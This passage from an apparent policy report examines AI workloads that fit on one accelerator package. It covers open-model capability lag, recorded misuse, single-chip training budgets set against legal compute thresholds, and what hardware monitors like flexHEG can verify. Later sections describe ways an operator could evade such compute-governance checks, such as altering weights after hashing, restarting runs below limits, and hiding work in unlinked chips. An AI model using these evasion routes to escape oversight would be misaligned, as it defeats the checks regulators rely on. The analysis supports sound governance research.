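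Models that fit in an 80 GB package lag further behind. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 by April 2025, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a 27-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode switched off matched the leading reasoning models of less than a year before.

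These gaps may also be closing. SemiAnalysis' comparison, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new type. They took about eight and a half months for the first reasoning models, and between five and six months for the first models that worked reliably as agents. Epoch AI's figures instead show the average lag growing, from three months up to October 2025 to four months after that. The difference may just reflect what each group measured.

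### Why scores may flatter small models

All of these estimates rely on benchmarks, which probably overstate how well open models do in practice. Most benchmark questions are public, so a developer can train a model on thousands of similar tasks and raise its score without making it much more useful for anything else. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that developers of small models are especially likely to optimise for particular benchmarks.

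Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose. They attribute the difference partly to the software around the model and largely to the tests being an imperfect stand-in for real work.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag than Epoch AI did, putting DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading closed models, according to the technology site Codersera. The gap was widest on a test of abstract visual puzzles (46 percent against 79 for GPT-5.5) and a software engineering test (44 against 78). If the same correction applied to models that fit in a single package, their lag would be closer to a year than to six months. That is speculative, since V4 Pro is only one model and Codersera is a second-hand source.

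Small models also store fewer facts. A model can learn to reason well with relatively few parameters, but each fact it memorises takes up capacity. One of Artificial Analysis' tests rewards correct answers and subtracts points for invented ones. Qwen3.8 27B does very well for its size on the company's overall index, but its score on this test is −6, according to *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). An attacker who asked such a model for an obscure technical detail would often get a confident mistake. Supplying the right documents reduces this problem, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

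An operator willing to wait can get better results from the same weights. Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 when it answers immediately, 283 with a little reasoning and 303 with the most reasoning it offers. That 41-point range is about as large as the gap between Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Fable 5.2. The extra reasoning takes time on the chip but adds almost no traffic to the links. Artificial Analysis found that one 15-billion-parameter model wrote about 84,000 tokens per task on its main index. Even if all of them left the package, they would total only about 336 KB.

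The length of tasks that a model can complete may be a better guide to what an attacker could do with it than exam scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements by the evaluation group METR, which times how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on this measure, close to Epoch AI's figure, and concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. Both findings again apply to the best open models, most of which need several packages.

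### Tests closest to harm

General ability is only loosely related to danger. For a model of this size, the most ambitious published test of dangerous abilities is still OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking and biology, which had modest results. It was a sensible model to test in August 2025, because Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model that would run on a single H100 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

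Models have improved since then, and the evidence has not kept up. OpenAI's reassuring findings describe gpt-oss-120b, which is 80 points below Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of today's best single-package models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is only 48 points below the strongest public model. Poor use of time held gpt-oss-120b back in the hacking tests. General training for long tasks addresses that weakness, so newer models may do better even without special training in hacking.

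Terminal-Bench is a very rough proxy for hacking ability. Like a hacking agent, a model taking the test types commands and reads the results. The 4-bit versions of both Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash complete about 83 percent of the tasks in version 2.1. But command-line skill is just as useful to a system administrator, and the tasks don't measure whether a model can break into a defended network without being noticed.

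A model's score can also rise without a change in its size. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, 38 days after its launch, and its score on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 to 42.3 percent. According to vLLM's guide, only the values of the weights had changed. A rule that classed models by size would have put both versions in the same class.

The best evidence in biology comes from a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while they carried out real laboratory tasks of the kind needed for work with viruses. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

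The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that outcome. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success, or more than doubled them.

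The trial's results apply to beginners doing practical work with mid-2025 models. It did not cover trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes, or earlier stages such as choosing a method. It also did not test models fine-tuned for the purpose.

The lag helps indicate how far the trial's result applies to models that fit in a single package. By the spring of 2026, models that fit in 80 GB had roughly caught up with the frontier of mid-2025, at least on benchmarks. The trial is a fair guide to what those models can do, though it probably overstates their ability because their factual knowledge is weaker. But the best models for a 288 GB package are now near the level of June 2026, about a year beyond the models in the trial, so the null result is little evidence about them.

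### Recorded misuse

Reports from the field show that people do misuse open models. They rarely show where the models ran.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new kind of attack, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. If so, the attackers didn't need a frontier model, and a lag of six months or a year behind the frontier offers defenders little protection against such attacks.

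But an attacker who uses an open model might not own a chip. More than 20 companies sell access to GLM-5.3-Flash, for example. One hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A customer who rents a model this way shares accelerators with thousands of others, and the hosting company can keep records and cut the customer off.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used a language model to write commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the malware to a Russian state hacking group. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fits easily in an 80 GB package, but the malware reached it over the internet, through the public service of the hosting company Hugging Face.

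In August, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware designed to use OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through software for running models locally. PromptLock, which appeared to be the first ransomware with its own private model, was a prototype by researchers at New York University. It shows that the approach is feasible but is not a case of misuse. The model didn't have to run on the victim's computer, because the malware could connect to a server elsewhere.

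The clearest evidence of harm from locally run models concerns sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, examined one dark-web forum and found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month. It judged that almost 3,000 broke British law. It also warned that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect this.

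These offenders need very little hardware. The first widely used open image generators had about a billion parameters, which take about 2 GB of memory at 16 bits. They run on an ordinary gaming computer, and a data-centre accelerator would mainly make them faster. Monitoring data-centre chips is therefore least likely to affect this harm, which is the most firmly documented.

Investigators can seldom identify the hardware that ran a model. They usually recover a malicious program, a log of network traffic or a collection of images, and the same weights produce much the same output on a gaming card, a rented H100 or a rack of accelerators. They are more likely to identify the hardware when they seize a computer or when a hosting company finds the activity in its own records. The first kind of case will mostly involve consumer hardware and the second data centres, so neither is a sound basis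 for estimating how common misuse on a single data-centre package is.

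## Training a model from scratch on one accelerator

The attackers in these cases used models that other people had trained. Someone who wants a model that nobody has published, such as a protein model whose developer kept the weights private, has to train one. Like fine-tuning, training from scratch can happen entirely inside one package, but it takes far more arithmetic, so the chip's speed usually becomes the limit before its memory does.

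In a year, one current accelerator can do about 2.8 × 10²² training operations, which is about 1/350 of the main threshold in the EU's AI Act. A language model trained with that much compute would be much weaker than those anyone can download. The same amount is more useful for research, because many of the experiments that led to today's models needed less.

### The budget for one year

A standard formula gives the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

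training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The forward pass takes 2 of the 6 operations. The backward pass takes the other 4, twice as many as in the LoRA job, because every weight now needs a gradient. Recomputing activations would add another 2.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood give the same figure, and 2,500 trillion for a version that draws more power. But Nvidia (2024) advertises 72 petaFLOPS of "training performance" for eight B200s, or 9,000 trillion operations a second each. In Lockwood's table, the B200 reaches that speed in training formats only with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. Sparsity lets the chip skip weights that are zero in a fixed pattern, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

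Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, a B200 does 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 2.8 × 10²² a year.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a day and a half on one B200. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 11 weeks. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. One B200 would need 11 years for that, and the model wouldn't fit in its memory.

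The first two examples use 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. By that rule, the best model to train in a full year on one accelerator has about 15 billion parameters. Its training state takes about 246 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so training it requires a 288 GB package or one of the memory-saving recipes.

Developers now usually train small models for much longer than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model with about 4 billion parameters and a training schedule of 6 trillion tokens, or 1,500 per parameter. By the formula, that schedule takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or five years on one B200. The true figure is probably higher, since the model's "looped" design reuses layers. A lone operator with one B200 could train a model of this size on about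 a fifth as much text in a year.

An attacker who wants a general language model would therefore do much better to download one.

### What a link monitor would see

Unlike the jobs described earlier, a run from scratch doesn't load weights over the links, because the software fills the weights with random numbers inside the package. The links carry the training text instead. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 140 billion tokens at 4 bytes each come to 560 GB, but spread over 11 weeks this is only about 86 KB a second.

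Saved copies of the training state are easier to spot. Operators normally save one at intervals during a long run so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. The weights, their 32-bit copies and Adam's two averages take 14 bytes per parameter, or 98 GB for this model. Saving one copy a day would send out 7.4 TB over the whole run, in bursts of about two seconds. An operator could save less often, or not at all, and accept the risk of starting again.

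### Lower precision

Accelerators do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia gives 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the newer B300. If training could use 40 percent of those peaks, the annual total would rise to 5.7 × 10²² operations on a B200 with 8-bit numbers, 1.1 × 10²³ on a B200 with 4-bit numbers, and 1.9 × 10²³ on a B300 with 4-bit numbers. The B300 could then do the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3 in about 20 months.

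Four-bit training does work. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4 bits. It scored 62.58 percent on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in 8 bits, and did slightly worse at coding. They kept about 16 percent of the main layers in 16 bits, because training broke down when they quantised every layer. (On one B200 at the 16-bit rate, this run would take about 25 years.)

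The gain in speed can be much smaller than the peak speeds suggest. Dory's developers used Nvidia's 4-bit method and finished each step only about 20 percent faster than with 16 bits. That gain would be expected if the multiplications done in 4 bits ran four times as fast as before and had taken only 22 percent of each step at 16 bits. Attention and the optimiser stayed at higher precision, and converting numbers between formats also takes time. With a 20 percent gain, the annual budget is 3.4 × 10²² operations and GPT-3's arithmetic takes nine years.

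Larger models spend more of their time on big multiplications and may gain more, so the budget for a current package is probably between 3 × 10²² and 10²³. Lower precision doesn't save much memory, because both projects kept the optimiser's copies of the weights and its averages in 32 bits.

### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training computation to decide which models need oversight. The table compares their thresholds with the 16-bit budget of one B200.

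| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Time on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³, as a guideline | enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3.5 years |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 350 years |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | in force since 1 January 2026 | 3,500 years |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | takes effect 1 January 2027 | 3,500 years |
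| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 3,500 years |

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the extra duties for these models as evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The National Law Review notes that this year's amendment to the Act postponed other duties but not these.

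The lower EU threshold is the only one a single package could reach. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines set it at 10²² FLOP before the Commission raised it tenfold. One B200 could reach the draft threshold in about four months.

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the number. California's law has applied since the start of 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's law takes effect next, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the start date. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) covers its scope, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers its start dates. No federal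 law sets a threshold. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Fine-tuning hardly changes this comparison. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states that California's total includes any later fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on one package adds almost nothing to it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* states that in the EU, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is more than a million times the computation of the 35-minute LoRA job described earlier.

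*California SB 53* (2025), as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, finds that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The EU can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. But the current pressure is to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected dozens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and CSIS counted about 18 above it in May. A higher threshold would be even further beyond what a single accelerator can train.

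### Biological models

Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the laws in the table has an equivalent. Most biological models would probably fall outside these laws anyway, because the laws cover models with a wide range of uses. Bird & Bird gives the example of a speech-transcription model, which doesn't count as general-purpose in the EU however much computation was used to train it.

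The largest biological models would take too long to train on one accelerator. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported that training its 98-billion-parameter protein model ESM3 required 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one B200 about 38 years. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. By the formula, that is 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly 80 years on one B200.

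Smaller models are much closer to being practical to train on one accelerator. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which would take about three and a half years on one B200. The first Evo had the same number of parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so one B200 could train it in a little over five months. The 3-billion-parameter protein models that Maiwald's group trained needed at least 2,400 H100-hours, or a little over six weeks on one B200, judging by the share of that computation that fine-tuning took.

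A patient operator with the right data could train a small but useful biological model from scratch on one accelerator. Such models are probably the best reason to worry about this kind of training.

### Small training runs in practice

GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has estimated that training it cost about $43,000 at the time. In early 2026, he reported that nanochat, a free training program, could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of standard tests in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The same computation would take one H100 about a day, or one B200 about half a day.

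In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which has an AI agent do this kind of work. According to a post by Karpathy quoted in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), the agent edits a training script of about 630 lines, runs it on a single GPU for exactly five minutes, keeps the change if the model's error falls, and tries again. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. Red Hat (2026) ran 198 experiments on one GPU with no human intervention.

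The gains so far are modest. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a session of ten and a half hours on one H100 in which the agent reduced the error measure by 2.82 percent. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, a setting whose best value depends on the hardware and the five-minute limit. But the agent also found that one part of the model lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission that skilled people had missed for months.

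Some critics told Karpathy that this was not new, because companies have automated the search for better model designs for years under the name AutoML. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy replied that the older methods were much weaker. They mostly vary a design at random or by imitating evolution, while an agent can read papers and form hypotheses.

In Red Hat's version, the agent is Anthropic's Claude, which runs on servers elsewhere, so Anthropic could in principle notice what the agent was doing. An operator could avoid this by running an open-weight model on a second package. The two packages would need to exchange only a few kilobytes of code and results every five minutes.

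### How much computation new algorithms need

If small experiments can produce better training methods, work on a single accelerator might do harm indirectly by making everyone's larger runs more efficient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested how far a limit on computation would prevent this. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

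Half of the innovations needed no more computation than training GPT-2 did. Barnett concluded that caps on computation alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The table converts some of Barnett's totals into time on one B200.

| Innovation | Year | Operations | Time on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of current language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
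| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 8 days |
| Grouped-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 25 days |
| A way to balance the load among experts | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 36 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5.5 years |

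Of the 36 totals, 25 fall within one B200's annual compute budget. But nine of the 25 come from work mainly on methods for training on many chips, such as ways to divide a model among them, or for models that would otherwise need many chips. Most of the nine used very little computation but a great deal of hardware at once. At least one of the other 16 involved training models too large for a single package.

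The older innovations also required less computation. Of the eight from 2024, only the load-balancing method would fit in the one-year budget. Barnett found that, excluding innovations with negligible totals, the computation used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and that the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028 if this growth continued. One B200 would take 35 years to perform that many operations.

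Barnett's totals could understate or overstate the computation that discovery requires. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, and whatever the leading closed laboratories found but didn't publish. But most of the researchers behind these innovations had plenty of computation and little reason to economise. Under a strict cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

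### Whether small findings hold at large scale

A method may help a small model but not a large one, or the reverse. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested made training the small model less than 10 times more efficient. Including improvements that other researchers had measured, the total was still less than 100 times.

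They attribute most of the difference to improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM at the smaller of two scales they tested, and 29 times less at the larger. The second was a correction to the rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text. The original rule was wrong partly because researchers derived it from models that were too small.

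This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions from small experiments, but it doesn't show they are useless. The Transformer produced the largest gain, and one B200 could run the experiments in its original paper in half a day. A small laboratory could have found it, although only a large one could have gained most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues also rely on small-scale trends continuing at large scale, because their evidence comes from models of at most 29 million parameters.

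Evidence from autoresearch is more encouraging for small experiments, though thin. VibeCodeHQ, a second-hand source, reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days on a 12-layer model, and that it found about 20 improvements, all of which were additive and also helped a 24-layer model. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that improvements overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but combining them gave a 7.9-fold gain. The difference between 12 and 24 layers is also very small compared with the gap between either model and a frontier model.

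How long the one-package budget will stay harmless depends on which side of this dispute is right. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. If that rate held for small runs, then in a little over five years a year-long run on one B200 could produce what takes 10²⁵ operations today, even without faster chips. Gundlach and colleagues' limit of a 100-fold gain over 11 years implies at most about 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, reaching the same point would take about 14 years. Neither estimate includes gains from training a small model on a stronger model's answers, which could shorten the time considerably.

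## Which promised guarantees depend on seeing inside one accelerator

Besides a limit on large training runs, the flexHEG reports by Petrie and colleagues list guarantees about how much computation went into a model, what data its developer used, which chips hold a copy, whether its safeguards are on, and whether a safety test was genuine. A monitor on the links can support some of these by itself. Others require information about what the accelerator did with the data after it arrived, and a single-package workload leaves few signs of that on the links.

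### Sorting the promises

Limits on cluster size suit a link monitor best. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then encrypts its outgoing data with a key that it gives only to approved recipients. A chip that isn't on the list can't read the traffic, so the operator can't secretly add thousands of accelerators to a small cluster. This works without anyone knowing what the chips are calculating. The same control over keys can keep a model's weights on approved devices.

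Rules about which models may run are harder to verify. A monitor can hash the weights as they load and compare the hash with a list of approved models. But the operator can then change the weights in HBM, by fine-tuning them or removing the model's refusals, and the recorded hash will still match the original file. Safeguards raise a similar problem because a filter that checks each answer is itself a program. The monitor would need to confirm that the filter ran and that its decision was enforced.

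Authorities could avoid some of this by approving every workload in advance. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities sign specific workloads as safe, for example one model running with particular safeguards. An interlock on every path could then admit only signed weights and signed code. If the accelerator executes its code faithfully, the monitor doesn't need to detect fine-tuning, because the interlock keeps out the code for it. This is probably the most a link monitor could do about a single package. However, researchers who write new kernels every week couldn't work on such a chip. A monitor in the network card also couldn't enforce the rule, because the host can send code to the accelerator over PCIe.

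The monitor could also inspect the data. Aarne and Petrie suggest that simple detectors on the guarantee processor might recognise and block risky kinds of biological data. Such detectors would be useful against small protein and genome models, whose training sequences have to cross a link. But on a chip that accepts any code, encryption can hide these sequences as easily as it hides text.

Looking inside the package wouldn't settle every question either, because harmful and harmless uses can involve the same calculations, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge.

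| Guarantee | What a monitor on every link can supply | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster has at most a given number of chips | which chips exchange data | nothing from inside the package |
| A model's weights went only to approved devices | encrypted transfers and a log of them | nothing from inside, if the weights can leave only in encrypted form |
| A model took less than a given amount of computation to train | which chips contributed | each chip's own count of operations |
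| Only an approved model is running | a hash of the weights as they load | assurance that nobody changed them afterwards |
| Safeguards are on | questions and answers, if readable | assurance that the safeguard code ran |
| The chip is not fine-tuning a model | commands, if readable | the operations the chip really performed |
| A safety test was genuine | the questions and the score | assurance about which model answered |
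| The user means no harm | very little | evidence from outside the computer |

Petrie and Aarne's estimates of the effort required follow a similar order. They allow four person-years for basic checks, such as how many accelerators are linked and how many operations went into a result, and ten or more to explore harder ones, such as whether gradient descent or reinforcement learning is taking place. The harder checks rely on access to the inside of the package. Petrie and Aarne want the developer to declare each operation as it runs. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the operations, using data from the accelerator's memory, and compare the results.

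### How flexHEG counts operations across accelerators

Petrie and Aarne work out the limit on total training computation in more detail than any other guarantee. A developer might claim that 80 percent of a data centre is serving customers and 20 percent is training, when the whole site is training one model. To catch this, the interlocks keep a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data they hold.

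The count begins with a power cycle, which clears anything left in the accelerator's memory. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero. Whenever its accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. A's log now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If the chips passed on a single running total instead, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for each chip prevent this double counting, and a log of a million chips takes only about 30 MB.

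A developer could evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the weights, and loading them again as if they were ordinary training data. The interlock therefore records a hash and the size of everything that enters from outside. An auditor might have to vouch for the data, or the interlock might block it until it is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

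All of this comes from the links except the number each chip adds for its own work. The traffic shows which chips contributed, but not how much. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can obtain that number, and suggest getting it from performance counters, the kernel code or an estimate based on power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that counting operations on the chip still needs research and development. It notes that the H100 already has suitable counters, but that Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

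For a large training run, a rough estimate of the computation might be enough. If 16,000 accelerators exchange data for two months, an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the time to get a useful upper limit. For one chip, the same calculation gives only the most it could have done, which is the same whether it ran a chatbot, trained a protein model or sat idle. Petrie and Aarne's remark that a single accelerator may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications applies especially here, because there are no other chips to put the multiplications in context.

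### A thousand accelerators with no traffic between them

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accelerators and runs a separate copy of the 70-billion-parameter example model on each. At the rate estimated earlier for training on a B200, the chips can together do up to 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations a year. But no chip receives data from another, so each log covers one chip and totals at most 2.8 × 10²² operations for the year. The flexHEG count correctly measures the computation behind each separate result, but it doesn't measure the operator's total.

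With a monitor on every link, an inspector could still compare the logs and see that the chips were running copies of one file. The weights count as outside data, so the same hash and the same 141 GB would appear in all 1,000 logs. An operator could prevent this by encrypting each copy with a different key, but a rule that somebody must vouch for large files would then catch the encrypted copies.

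A monitor at the edge of the data centre would see less. If the model came over the network, it would cross the edge once, and the operator could then copy it to all 1,000 chips inside. With one user per chip at 57 tokens a second, the chips would produce about 5 billion tokens a day. At 200 bytes per token with packaging, that is about 1 TB a day, less than a thousandth of what one 100-gigabit link can carry. The monitor would not see whether the chips were exchanging data, so it couldn't distinguish 1,000 separate copies from a cluster working on one job.

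The edge record could still be useful in an audit. In the scheme by Cankaya and colleagues, the auditor checks a random sample of the recorded hashes against the operator's declared jobs. They calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. If one of the 1,000 chips ran a secretly altered model and handled as many questions as the others, about one record in a thousand would be false. To notice the alteration, the auditor must be able to repeat the computation exactly enough, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to other work. The audit also can't expose a chip that spends the month fine-tuning and sends nothing out.

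Petrie and colleagues point out that someone could also train several specialist models and route each question to the right one. The models exchange so little data that the chips can't easily detect that they form one system, and each model stays under a limit that the whole system might exceed. The researchers expect this approach to reduce performance somewhat and suggest setting the limits lower to account for such systems.

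### Accounting for chip-hours

An inspector could instead ask the operator to account for how the chips were used over time. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term they take from Baker, whose group later published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The operator keeps a register of jobs, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the operator argues that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden job.

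This argument works much better for large jobs than for small ones. A thousand accelerators provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 35 percent of them, so an operator who can account for 99 percent of the hours has ruled out such a run. But the remaining 1 percent is enough for 150,000 of the 35-minute LoRA jobs described earlier.

An operator may be able to hide other work even in the hours of chip use it has explained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. This second forward pass accounts for about two of every eight operations, so an operator who declares it but skips it could free up to a quarter of the chip's time for other work.

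### Agreements that allow inference and limit training

Scher and Thiergart also propose a rule that doesn't require seeing inside the chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 accelerators. The chips in a pod could communicate freely, but the connection out of the pod would be very slow. It could carry text for inference but not the corrections that pods have to share in a large training run.

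They test the idea on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model. If pods shared corrections in the usual way, each would need to send about 131 GB a second, roughly 1.5 million times as much as the text it would exchange during inference. Newer training methods need far less communication, so they assume a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13.1 MB a second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB a second, which would still make such training about 100 times slower. Loading the model at that rate would take about 75 days, so they would open a faster connection, perhaps every 48 hours.

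Single-package training stays well below this limit. The LoRA job needs 20 MB of text over 35 minutes, or less than 10 KB a second, and its 0.4 GB adapter could be sent out in under an hour. Even training the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch needs about 86 KB a second. Separate LoRA jobs on all 128 chips in a pod would together exceed the limit, but the operator could load all their text, about 2.6 GB, while the fast connection was open.

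Scher and Thiergart's stated goal is to stop large training runs, and they list the low burden on smaller ones as an advantage. But they expect substantial danger to come from inference and from further training of finished models, and they warn that developers may eventually spend most of their computation generating text for a model to learn from. Unlinked accelerators can generate that text. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable for regulation. It rates limits imposed by outside networking equipment as feasible in the near term, and limits built into chips as speculative.

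### Whether the gap matters

The flexHEG designers know about small workloads and mostly accept them. Petrie and colleagues write that "imposing restrictions on small-scale computation is practically always largely futile", because people who want to do harm can always find some unmonitored chips. They also suggest that small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside could be exempt from detailed checks, and a lone accelerator is the smallest possible cluster.

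Consumer graphics cards are the main reason. Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that the best gaming cards were not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. They would probably exempt these cards from the regime, although a malicious buyer could use them to run and fine-tune models. They argue that such buyers would have nothing very dangerous to run, because the regime would prevent them from getting the weights of powerful models. They also expect whoever has the most computation to stay ahead and to use stronger models for defence.

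The first part of that answer is weaker now, because developers publish models that are only months behind the frontier, and no enclosure can protect weights that anyone can download. This also strengthens the objection about consumer cards. A high-end gaming card can run a model not far behind the best that fit in a data-centre package, so monitoring every H100 would do little to stop one person from misusing a published model.

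The objection is much weaker when applied to a thousand accelerators. Aarne and Petrie themselves argue that anyone who bought consumer cards in bulk would attract attention. A state that has signed an agreement already owns thousands of data-centre chips in known buildings, and can use them for separate jobs without buying anything. Accelerator packages also hold larger models than they used to, so an unchanged rule that exempts small clusters permits more every year. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that lowering the limits to cover small jobs would disrupt a great deal of harmless research and business.

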